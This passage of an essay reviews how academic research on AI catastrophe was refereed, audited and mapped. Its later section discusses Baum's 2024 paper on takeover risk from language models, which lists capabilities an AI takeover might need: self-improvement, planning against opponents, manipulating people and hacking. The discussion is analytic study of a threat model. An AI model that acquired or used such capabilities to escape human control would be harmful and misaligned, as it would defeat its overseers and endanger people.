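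One person who replied to Growiec had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review "after many rejections", and thought that papers on surviving nuclear winter were even harder to publish. If that is typical, part of the difficulty comes from writing about unprecedented disasters of any kind. In a later comment, Growiec gave a more ordinary explanation than fear of death: reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, editors avoid risk, and small changes to established theory are much easier to publish.

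### A review in public

Copernicus, a publisher of earth science journals, posts referees' comments and authors' replies online, so readers can see how referees treated *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, a 2025 study by Jehn, Engler and colleagues that maps the field's literature. The study makes few claims about how AI works, so the exchange reveals little about technical review, but it does show how sympathetic and knowledgeable referees respond to a paper.

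Both referees liked the paper from the start. The first wanted more on how the field could balance its topics better, include more women and more researchers from outside a few countries, and get governments to take up its ideas faster. This referee also suggested comparing it with other young fields that had become established. The authors rewrote three parts of their discussion, adding, for example, that climate scientists had gained influence through regular joint assessments and that disaster researchers hold conferences with practitioners.

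The second referee thought that the paper "clearly warrants publication" but disputed the authors' claim that the preoccupation with AI came from the field's origins. The referee replied that Bostrom's 2002 paper had only a paragraph on AI, that the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* had a single chapter on it, and that the field had older roots in the fear of nuclear war. The authors corrected the passage to describe a focus on AI that grew over time. They also added the history the referee had asked for, on the atomic scientists, Bertrand Russell and the anti-nuclear movement, some of it almost in the referee's own words.

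The same referee asked which works had been most influential and suggested further reading on policy. The authors added a paragraph on influence and cited the suggested papers. Denkenberger co-wrote one of these, a review of emergency foods for a global famine. He published in both *Futures* special issues and founded the charity where Florian Jehn, the lead author of the mapping study, works. The referee had once considered writing a survey of the field too, so was plainly an insider or close to it.

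Insider review did some good here, since an outsider would probably have missed the mistake about 2002. But almost all the referees' requests were for more discussion, and the authors could agree to nearly all of them without giving up any conclusions. A hostile reader might have asked whether the search terms missed important work, or whether the groups of papers that the software found were real. Some referees are generous because a paper is good, and readers can at least judge whether that is the case when the reports are public.

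### Critics inside the field

Luke Kemp, one of Jehn's co-authors, had much more trouble with an earlier paper. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) attacked what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism with the views that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live and that the very long-run future should often decide what we do now. They argued that few people hold all of these views, and that definitions of existential risk based on them distort research and could justify dangerous policies. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre, so they were criticising their own field's leading ideas.

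In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how colleagues responded to the paper before it was published. The public version was the twenty-eighth, and more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many gave careful and friendly criticism. Others accused Cremer and her co-author of poor scholarship or bad intentions, and some senior researchers tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer thought the standard of proof had been "unbelievably high" compared with that for more orthodox papers. As an example of the lower standard, she wrote that the field had adopted differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it.

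Funding was a serious matter for these researchers. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it was about existential risk. Several grantmakers replied publicly to Cremer that such criticism would not count against anyone, and some offered to fund more of it. Their replies were reassuring, but they don't show that the senior researchers were wrong to see a danger, because people may censor themselves to please a funder who never asked them to.

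Another commenter thought the paper had been criticized because it was badly argued. It covered too much, often asserted claims without arguing for them, and ignored the standard replies. The commenter found it strange that, after more than twenty reviews, the paper still did not set out the case for differential technological development. Both explanations could be true. Distinguishing between them would require giving the same reviewers an equally ambitious and equally flawed paper that praised the orthodox view, and seeing whether they were as severe.

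These were informal reviewers, and the authors posted the paper on SSRN, a preprint site, so the episode is not direct evidence about any policy journal. But journals looking for experts on existential risk would have had to recruit referees from much the same group. If Cremer is right about that group, these referees would have been harder on papers that challenged the field's assumptions than on papers that shared them. A journal with strict referees could then still have published weak papers that shared those assumptions.

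Around the end of 2019, Baum defended conventional peer review on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to a reviewer of AI safety charities who considered it extremely bad at filtering research. Baum said that good journals screen out bad or unoriginal work, sort papers by subject and improve them through revision. He admitted that not all journals are good, but said he found significantly better work inside peer review than outside it. He also suggested that the Long-Term Future Fund, which had just assessed his institute, should have outside experts review grant applications on topics its staff did not know well.

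Baum had read far more of this literature than most people, but he had also edited and written a good part of it. His impression doesn't show whether journals improve papers or whether careful authors prefer to publish in them. He also didn't claim that reviewers had checked what the papers said about AI systems.

Deciding between Baum and Cremer would require reading the papers that journals rejected and the referee reports on those they accepted, and both are in editors' files. Public testimony is also lopsided. Authors write angry posts about bad rejections, but someone whose paper was accepted after two friendly reports has no reason to complain, and that is the case that worries critics of lax review. Growiec wrote that the CVs of economists who had moved into the subject showed how hard it was to publish, but CVs list only the successes. Editors could help without identifying anybody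 by counting how many papers on AI catastrophe they received, how many they desk-rejected, and how many they sent to a referee who had published in machine learning.

### Time and access

Even accepted papers took a long time. *Futures* took about eight and a half months to accept the classification paper by Avin and colleagues. Growiec submitted an earlier paper on existential risk from AI (Growiec 2024) to *Technological and Economic Development of Economy* on 6 July 2023. The journal accepted it eight months later and put it online on 10 July 2024. The paper begins with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, almost sixteen months before it appeared online.

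A delay of this length can ruin a paper about what current systems can do, but it does little harm to an argument about what any superintelligent machine would want. Growiec argued that journals should publish more theory because AI moves so fast that data on one model are out of date by the time the next arrives. Authors can avoid much of the harm by posting a preprint. *The Economics of p(doom)* was on arXiv in March 2025, so anyone could read it while eight journals were turning it down. But the authors did not yet have a version that an official or another economist would accept as a refereed source.

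Access varied even within a single issue. The paper by Avin and colleagues was free to read. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), the introduction to the same issue, appeared on 11 July 2018, but the University of Exeter's repository record shows that Elsevier's policy required the university to withhold its free copy until 11 July 2019. Readers without a subscription could have asked the authors for a copy, but few people do that for a five-page introduction.

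Baum defended paywalled journals, arguing that much research is for other experts, who generally have subscriptions and care about a journal's prestige. He noted that open-access journals typically charge authors hundreds or thousands of dollars, which a small institute might prefer to spend on research. His argument is reasonable for university academics but less reasonable for reporters, officials and engineers at AI companies, many of whom have no subscription to *Futures*. Baum also urged organisations to put their papers on their own websites, and his institute hosts a free version of the 2015 introduction.

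## Content audits: how well the published papers argue

In a content audit, researchers judge a defined set of published papers by stated criteria. "Speculative", "wrong" and "poorly refereed" are separate complaints, though critics of this literature often treat them as one. A claim is speculative if nobody can test it yet, and wrong if the evidence contradicts it. A paper was poorly refereed if a competent reader could have found a fault before publication and nobody made the author fix it. A careful paper about machines that don't exist yet will be speculative, but it may be neither wrong nor poorly refereed.

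### Eighty-one papers on uncontrollable AI

The most relevant audit comes from technology assessment, a field that studies the social effects of new technology, largely to advise governments. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked what authors take for granted when they describe AI escaping human control. The German research ministry funded the work. The team's institute in Karlsruhe, ITAS, described early attention to possible risks as essential in its project description, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, so the team apparently didn't start by dismissing the subject.

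On 27 September 2024 the authors searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that index selected journals and conference proceedings. They looked for works that combined AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI" or uncontrollable AI. They found 159 results in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science, 233 in all. Removing duplicates left 188, and reading the abstracts cut those to 110. At least two of the three authors read each of these in full, and they dropped another 29 that didn't meet their criteria, leaving 81.

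They asked how each paper defined AI, connected it to existential risk, and handled time and probability. They also asked which material, economic, institutional and social conditions each paper discussed.

Many papers defined AI by comparing it with people. Some cited the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, or machines' victories at chess and Go. Others listed abilities, such as planning and persuasion, in which a dangerous system would have to beat people. A "considerable proportion" brought in consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author defined intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another drew the line between the short term and the long term at the moment when machines become conscious of themselves. Bareis and colleagues found that authors tended to assume machine consciousness without explaining how it would arise. They also found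 that authors moved from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work, without defining the latter.

The complaint about consciousness is serious, because the usual argument for an AI takeover doesn't depend on AI being conscious. A chess program can win without feeling anything, and a system could gather resources and resist correction in the same way. Authors who made consciousness a condition therefore added a weak and unnecessary assumption, and a referee who knew the argument should have told them so. But Bareis and colleagues put some quite different papers under this heading. Leonard Dung's paper on AI suffering, for example, is about what people should do given that machines might one day suffer, which doesn't require assuming that they will.

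Researchers in the field, including Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, have made similar complaints about vague terms. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that even writers who discuss loss of control at length don't first establish what control is.

Bareis and colleagues called calculated risks and thresholds "very widespread". Dung argued in *AI & Society* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. In the same journal, according to the reviewers, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini suggested that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Alexey Turchin, in *Futures*, gave a 5% chance of AGI within a few years and proposed a limit on acceptable risk. Bareis and colleagues objected that such figures make guesses look objective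 and turn their authors into "experts". Dung's conclusion seems incompatible with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. *AI & Society* evidently took no position on the question, so a reader could not use its approval to choose between them.

The reviewers' strongest finding was that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, money, companies or politics that AI depends on. Most treated its progress as something that would happen by itself. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Philosophical Studies* that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence. Another author compared uncontrollable AI with corporate capitalism. Bareis and colleagues concluded that AI catastrophe was closer to a "wishful worry" than to a plausible future that policymakers must prioritise.

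### Testing the audit

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The reviewers studied papers about AI, not AI itself, and a bad argument for a claim doesn't make the claim false. They do show that some weak arguments got past referees at indexed journals. This contradicted the reviewers' hypothesis that indexing would guarantee rigorous scrutiny, including of argument quality.

The article gives hardly any counts, so it is hard to know how common the weak arguments were. It uses terms like "many" and "a considerable proportion", so machine consciousness might have come up in 15 papers or in 50. It also doesn't report how often two readers agreed about the same paper. The quoted passages are striking, but some may come from the worst papers in the set.

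The audit is also weak evidence about policy journals. It cites roughly thirty papers that appear to come from its corpus, of which six were in *AI & Society*, one (Turchin's) was in *Futures*, and none were in *Foresight* or *Risk Analysis*. It also cites Bostrom's 2013 article in *Global Policy*, but as a work that other authors rely on, and it may not be one of the 81 papers in the corpus. The audit doesn't sort the corpus by journal, so seven is a minimum for these journals, but the titles are public in *Full list of literature corpus* (2025).

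The other examples came from journals of philosophy, bioethics, religion and AI research, from conference proceedings, and from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The two clearest cases of the fault both appeared outside policy journals. The author who defined intelligent machines as sentient wrote in *Scientia et Fides*, a journal about science and religion. The one who divided history at the point when machines become self-conscious spoke at a conference of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. At least one of these cases appeared at a venue where one might have expected technical referees.

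A case against the policy journals would also need a comparison group, such as preprints on the same questions, and Bareis and colleagues had none. *Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, may at least assemble the material for such a comparison. It covers "threat models", or accounts of how AI could lead step by step to an existential catastrophe, and draws on both academic databases and the Alignment Forum. The reviewers registered their method in advance, but in May 2026 they were still collecting documents and had no results. They plan to catalogue the accounts and identify disagreements, so somebody else would have to grade the arguments.

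Bareis and colleagues judged the papers by the standards of their own field, which expects anyone describing a future technology to discuss who would own it, what it would run on and who would benefit. This standard is good for forecasts but much less suitable for arguments about principles. For example, they cite a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that uses the theory of computation to argue that no general procedure could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, and discussing chip supply would not improve that proof. They also complain that computer scientists and engineers dominate the corpus, although many of the papers they quote are by philosophers.

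The choice of search terms also affected what the audits found. A search for "rogue AI" will find dramatic writing, and the authors then list "going rogue" among the phrases that make the debate too emotional. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) used a different search and selected 86 of 1,781 documents. Its 13 categories of risk covered environmental harm, structural discrimination and governance failures as well as loss of control. Academics had therefore written a good deal about AI's place in society, but often in papers that did not call the problem existential. Some wrote about both, as in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, which describes how many smaller harms could weaken a society until a shock caused an irreversible collapse.

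Thorstad's case for a slowdown relied partly on weaker growth in hardware, but models have kept improving quickly since the search, through new training methods as well as more computing power. This makes it harder to fault an author writing in 2019 for expecting fast progress. It doesn't prove that machine intelligence will grow at a runaway pace, and power stations and chip factories are still slow to build.

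The audit itself misnames the system that mastered Go. Bareis and colleagues call it "Aleph Alpha", which is a German AI company, but the system was DeepMind's AlphaGo. *AI and Ethics* accepted the article three months after receiving it, and nobody corrected the name. The mistake doesn't matter to the argument, but a machine learning referee would notice it, and the paper criticises other people's rigour. Journals that publish critics of AI catastrophe research evidently have trouble finding technical referees too.

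### Numbers for unprecedented events

People inside the field had already audited its probability estimates. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2024, a reprint of a 2020 *Futures* paper), Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to AI. They informally rated each estimation method from "very low" to "high" on four criteria: rigour (making good use of the limited evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could use the method), and utility (whether the results would help in choosing policies and persuade the people who had to act on them).

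Every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion. Most used surveys of experts. One, by Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, used a fault tree, in which the analyst starts with a disaster and works backwards through what would have to go wrong. The table shows how Beard and colleagues rated these methods, along with individual opinion and the structured elicitation they wanted researchers to use more.

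| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

In structured elicitation, experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. An ordinary survey just pools their answers, which can be misleading even if every expert is sensible. Suppose three experts put the chance that someone builds a superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 50% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two median answers gives a 25% risk of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%, so a journalist could honestly report either 25%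 or 9%.

Beard and colleagues were most critical of researchers who kept repeating poor estimates when better ones were available. Several works cited an estimate from a 2006 working paper that its author never published and that Beard and colleagues could not find online. Researchers on existential risk often cited a figure for supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists thought too pessimistic. In a dispute over risky influenza research, two sides used the same simple model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

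They blamed reputation for much of this. Admitting uncertainty makes an author seem less credible, and setting out the reasoning clearly makes mistakes easier to find. They also thought that the media and policymakers may respond better to a single number from a famous person than to a group's careful estimate. If so, authors who wanted legitimacy had a reason to be less rigorous, and publishing in a journal would not remove that reason.

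Baum's reply, also in *Futures*, was friendly but raised a problem that the audit had left out. The probability of an event is different from the probability that it ends civilisation. He separated them:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that it then causes harm at least as bad as the collapse of civilisation. If the chance of a nuclear war were 10% and one such war in twenty would end civilisation, the existential risk would be 0.5%. Quoting the 10% as the existential risk would overstate it twentyfold. Estimating P₂ means studying how survivors would cope, which takes different expertise from studying how wars start.

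Baum also noticed that the easiest methods tended to give the worst results, so better analysis would generally take more work. He thought that people only sometimes need a probability to make a decision, and that analysts should start with the decision. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) agreed there was a trade-off but thought researchers could easily become more rigorous without making their methods harder to use. They also questioned the term "existential catastrophe", because it can either describe an event or pass a moral judgement on it. Baum's reply and their answer were both published by the end of July 2020.

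*Futures* acted as a journal should when it published an unflattering study of a field it had helped to establish, followed by two rounds of argument about it in the same year. An insider who thought the numbers were poor could say so in print. But all four participants were committed to the subject and worked in or with the field's own institutes, and they argued over methods without withdrawing any particular claim about AI. A journal can correct its field only if people change what they do. The 81 papers in Bareis and colleagues' corpus can't show whether they did, since many came out before 2020, but complaints about invented probabilities continued, including from Growiec's referees.

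### An objection to all such probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that better methods wouldn't make these forecasts reliable enough to guide government decisions. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic exercise, but they say a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain where the number came from.

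They consider three possible explanations. A forecaster can extrapolate from similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because the frequency of large impacts can be estimated from the frequency of small ones and some physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The last possibility is to trust the forecaster's judgement, but forecasters' estimates vary enormously.

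The main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records gave estimates and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. The upper quarter of the experts said 12% or more, at least 100 times what the lowest quarter of the forecasters said. The tournament closely resembled the structured exercise that Beard and colleagues had wanted for AI. It made the disagreement clearer but did little to reduce it, since few people changed their minds.

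We can't use forecasters' records on other questions to decide whom to believe, because someone who always exaggerated tiny risks could still keep an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

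They also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Selection could also lower the estimates, since someone who thought AI very likely to kill everyone might refuse to build it.

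The best reply is that their argument counts against low numbers too. If no track record can show whether a forecaster who says one in a million is more accurate than one who says 1%, a government has no good reason to rely on the lower figure, and it must still decide whether to act. An earlier working paper, Rowe and Beard's *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), pointed out that people use probabilities for different purposes. An insurer needs an accurate figure, but someone setting priorities may need only to know which of two risks is larger, and groups trying to coordinate may need only an upper or lower limit they can agree on. The paper discussed an estimate that put the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%. Rowe and Beard thought the 7% upper limit was itself a reason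 to pay attention, even though officials might dismiss such a wide range as ignorance.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should ban a technology because a survey found a median of 3%. Their argument is much weaker against cheap precautions or policies that would work tolerably well whether the risk was large or small. Journal referees can check the arithmetic and ask for a range, but they cannot supply the missing evidence. A peer-reviewed probability looks more authoritative than the same guess on a blog, though it may rest on no more evidence.

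### One paper from *Risk Analysis*

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024), included in the 2025 special issue of *Risk Analysis*, is a useful test because it is mostly about systems that existed, so a referee could check it. Baum asked whether systems such as GPT-4 could take over the world and cause a catastrophe. He considered two kinds of scenario, one in which a single system rapidly becomes far more capable and seizes control, and one in which people gradually hand the economy to many systems until they can no longer take it back.

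Drawing mainly on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he listed six capabilities that a takeover might require. The AI could improve its own intelligence, plan against intelligent opponents, manipulate people, hack computers, develop new technology and do economically valuable work. He added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic, and combined them in a simple model:

R = P_T × P_K

P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and it depends on the six capabilities. P_K is the probability that an AI with that ability would use it and cause a catastrophe, and it depends on the AI's goals. Baum thought the theory too uncertain to put numbers into the equation. This was consistent with his view in 2020 that decisions don't always need a probability.

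He then compared the list with published evidence on language models. The models had each of the six capabilities to some degree, but showed substantial promise only in manipulating people and in economic work. They fell well short in self-improvement, hacking and research, and were very weak at planning, which he thought was arguably the most important capability. He concluded that a takeover by current models was unlikely, perhaps very unlikely. Future models were harder to judge because experts disagreed about whether deep learning, the method behind them, had fundamental limits. He thought it seemed to have such limits, and that the continuing risk was probably low.

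Baum's paper, which Bareis and colleagues don't cite, also covers several of the material conditions they found missing elsewhere: shortages of training data, the cost of computing, the concentration of chip manufacturing in Taiwan, environmental damage and AI companies' losses.

A specialist referee would probably have first questioned Baum's treatment of goals. Baum wrote that the goal of a language model is to identify the best next "token", a word or piece of text, and imagined a model converting the world into a factory for doing so. But a model trained to predict tokens does not necessarily have the goal of predicting them. Evolution favored people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception. Developers had also trained chatbots such as ChatGPT on people's ratings of their answers, so prediction was only part of the training. Baum acknowledged in a footnote that some researchers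 prefer to say that models have "objectives" and not goals, but he still based most of his discussion of dangerous goals on token prediction. The paper should have given more space to what goals training actually produces, which is a central question in technical alignment research.

The evidence on planning also needed checking. Baum's main example was that GPT-4 struggled to write sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order. This task requires thinking ahead, but it is very different from planning a campaign against human opponents. He cited other studies that found similar weaknesses, so his conclusion about the models of the time was reasonable. A referee could have asked whether the failure came from the technology or from making the model answer immediately. In September 2024, two months after the date on Baum's manuscript, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to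 reason at length before answering.

Baum makes a smaller mistake in the text after the equation in his accepted manuscript, where he writes that P_T depends on dangerous goals but must have meant P_K. The mistake is harmless because the equation is right, but it was not corrected before acceptance, even though two anonymous reviewers, an editor and a colleague had commented on drafts. Baum's claim that the most capable models for research were custom-built and less useful for other tasks was more questionable, since general models such as GPT-4 were already competing well with specialised ones.

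Language models have improved since 2024, and much of the comparison is now out of date. Baum found that people were using them as tools for hacking, but thought they would need further abilities to run an operation by themselves. By 2025 programmers were routinely using AI agents that could write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. This is the kind of sustained, independent work that he had found missing, though it is not the same as breaking into a defended network.

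Planning has improved too. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold medal. Proofs at that level take far more thinking ahead than reversing a sentence, though solving set problems isn't the same as designing weapons or outwitting governments.

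Baum had said he would be much more worried about self-improvement if existing models were doing most of the leading research on new ones. AI companies now use their models to write much of their code, but writing code is only part of that research.

Baum's broad conclusion that existing systems probably couldn't take over may still be correct. But it rested largely on their weakness at planning, which is much less reassuring now than it was in 2024. P_K, the part of his model that depends on a system's goals, remains poorly understood.

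Better refereeing could have improved Baum's treatment of goals and his evidence on planning, but no referee in 2024 could have checked his findings against the models of 2026. His suggestion that deep learning had fundamental limits now looks much weaker, though he stated it cautiously and explained why he might be wrong. He also recommended that governments watch for improvements in the capabilities he listed and be ready to respond, possibly by stopping development until the danger had passed. Several of those capabilities have since improved a great deal. An official who still cited the paper as reassurance would be relying on findings about old models and ignoring its advice to watch for such improvements and be ready to respond.

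## Maps of the literature: whether the work was isolated

Even a well-argued paper may reach only a small circle of people who read the same books and cite one another. Researchers can detect such a circle by comparing hundreds of reference lists, but not by reading papers one at a time.

### Shared references

Bibliographic coupling measures how similar two papers are by how many references they share. If eight works appear in both papers' reference lists, the simplest method gives the pair a link of strength 8.

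A coupling link between two papers doesn't mean that either author has read the other. Van Eck and Waltman (2014) explain in *Visualizing bibliometric networks* that a direct citation is a clearer sign that two papers are related. But most pairs of papers have none, so maps based on direct citations often have very few connections, while maps based on coupling have many more.

The simple count has a weakness. Nearly everyone who writes about existential risk cites the same few classics, so two papers can share several references and have little else in common. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, recommend "fractional counting" instead. Each reference in a paper is worth one point, which the method divides equally among all the other papers that cite the same work. If five others cite it, each link gets 1/5 of a point. If 500 others cite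 it, each link gets 1/500. The link between the two papers in the example then depends heavily on which eight works they share:

| The eight shared references | Simple count | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|
| Eight works with 1 other citing paper each | 8 | 8 |
| Five works with 5 other citing papers each, and three with 200 each | 8 | 1.015 |
| Eight works with 200 other citing papers each | 8 | 0.04 |

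Once every pair of papers has a score, software sorts the papers into clusters whose members are more strongly linked to one another than expected by chance. People then read the papers in each cluster and name it.

### Ten clusters

Jehn and colleagues used this method to map research on global catastrophic and existential risk. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, and found 3,437 documents containing either term. They removed roughly half because these had no references in common with the main group. They also removed very small clusters, documents with hardly any links, and clusters that most of the researchers considered irrelevant, such as papers about the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

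One cluster contains the field's foundational texts, including Bostrom's 2002 paper. The others cover AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These totals include some irrelevant papers, but a separate bibliography that researchers checked by hand shows the same trend. About a quarter of each year's publications were on AI, and nearly all the other clusters included some discussion of it.

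A quarter of 150 is fewer than 40 papers a year. By comparison, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing, for the years 2020 to 2025. A machine learning researcher could easily miss the whole literature on AI catastrophe without meaning to.

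The AI cluster has one of the map's largest overlaps with the foundational texts. Climate papers also overlap strongly with these texts, but their links to all the other clusters are more even. AI catastrophe research seems to have grown as a branch of existential risk studies, drawing on the same basic texts. The overlap doesn't show that AI catastrophe researchers ignored computer science. All the papers on the map use the field's vocabulary, and Jehn and colleagues don't report what share of the AI papers' references were to machine learning research.

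The map can also make the field's reach look wider than it was. Most papers in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" loosely to mean something very dangerous, rather than in Bostrom's sense, so they don't necessarily share any ideas with the field.

### Where the papers appeared, and who wrote them

Baum wrote in his 2014 newsletter that *Futures* had probably published more research on global catastrophic risk than any other journal. Ten years later, *Futures* and *AI & Society* were among the most common outlets on the map, but Jehn and colleagues found no journal that served the whole field. They wrote that *Futures* appears only in the foundational cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk.

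"Only" is too strong, because their descriptions of the clusters contradict it. They discuss at least seven *Futures* articles in five other clusters, including Ćirković's on AI and others on ecosystem collapse, geoengineering and food after a catastrophe. Their governance cluster also includes an *AI & Society* article that proposes a peace treaty to prevent war with a superintelligent AI. Their chart may show only the most common journals in each cluster. Still, *Futures* seems to have mattered most for the field's general concepts and *AI & Society* for papers on AI.

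Jehn and colleagues describe 22 works as typical examples of the AI cluster. Two appeared in *AI & Society* and one in *Futures*, but none in *Foresight*, *Risk Analysis* or *Global Policy*. The rest appeared on preprint sites, in handbooks, and in journals of philosophy, law, ethics, public administration and small business. One came from a conference on AI ethics, but none came from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Because the works were chosen as examples, the proportions are only a rough guide. But if futures, risk and policy journals published about one in seven of the academic papers on AI catastrophe, they can't have been the main reason for the work's isolation, since most of the other outlets were just as far from machine learning.

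A small group of authors wrote most of the foundational papers, and Baum wrote far more of them than anyone else. Research on food security was even more concentrated, largely around David Denkenberger and his colleagues. The AI cluster had many more authors for its size, so it is less likely that a few friends were refereeing and citing one another's AI papers. That risk was greater for the general work on existential risk that those papers relied on. Many authors in the AI cluster may also have written one paper on the subject and never returned to it, which would do little to connect the field with others.

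The field was also narrow in geography and gender. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of publications, and about three-quarters of all authors were men, including the ten most prolific. Many of the most prolific authors worked at four American or British organisations. Researchers elsewhere had few places to start working on these risks.

### What the search missed

Jehn's map is based on a search for two phrases, so it misses relevant papers that don't use them. His own paper on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war isn't on the map because it never mentions global catastrophic or existential risk. He and his co-authors suggest that this is common in detailed work. Someone testing a particular measure against pandemics may have human extinction in mind but see no need to mention it.

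The gap is probably much larger for AI. A researcher can publish a method for detecting deception in a language model without using the words "existential risk". Academic catalogues also leave out the forums, and Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found only a small fraction of alignment research in conventional academic outlets.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety, whether or not it mentioned extinction. The review found work on a wide range of risks throughout the life of an AI system, and challenged the idea that the field is mostly about existential risk. Some of this work could help prevent a catastrophe even if its authors don't consider it catastrophe research. A map of the literature based on the phrase "existential risk" leaves out most of this work, so it doesn't show how far apart the policy journals and technical alignment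 research are.

Some papers that use the search terms are still missing from the clusters. The unconnected half of the search results included Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field. Neither was isolated in any ordinary sense. Cremer and Kemp spent much of their paper arguing with Bostrom and his colleagues, so they almost certainly cited the same works. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAlex's reference lists are sometimes wrong or missing, which is the more likely explanation here. They searched the unconnected documents by hand and discussed the relevant ones separately, but did not count them in the 1,105.

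The same difficulty arises with nuclear war, which has no cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues treat this as a sign of separation. They're partly right, since nuclear scholars had their own community decades before anyone spoke of existential risk, and most never adopted the term. But the search would have left these scholars out even if catastrophe researchers cited them often. Several papers in the food cluster are about surviving a nuclear winter, and they have to use the climate research on it.

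### Separation at the same conferences

AI safety and AI ethics are a useful pair to compare when judging isolation, because researchers in both fields study harm from AI and many publish at the same conferences. AI ethics researchers have concentrated on present harms such as discrimination, while AI safety researchers have focused more on what increasingly capable systems might do.

Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship in the 6,442 papers on either subject in their conference collection. About 83% of the links between co-authors joined people on the same side. Contact between the two sides evidently depended on a small number of people. More than 85% of the connections between the sides came from 5% of the papers, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of same-side links to about 91%.

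The division may be less clean than it appears from these figures. The researchers classified papers by keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects, even if they usually worked with colleagues from one side.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and only 59 papers made a real attempt to connect the two fields.

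Someone who tests a loan algorithm for racial bias has no particular reason to discuss AI takeover, but their paper would get the lowest score for leaving it out, so a disengaged paper isn't necessarily hostile or ignorant. The figure still shows how rarely researchers engage with problems other than their own, even when people in a neighbouring field are at the same conference.

Neither study covered the policy journals, so they provide no direct evidence about the papers in *Futures* or *AI & Society*. But they weaken the assumption that AI catastrophe researchers would have joined technical discussions if they had published in machine learning venues. A shared venue makes contact possible, but researchers also need a shared problem, or at least a colleague who works in both areas.

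### Established, according to its members

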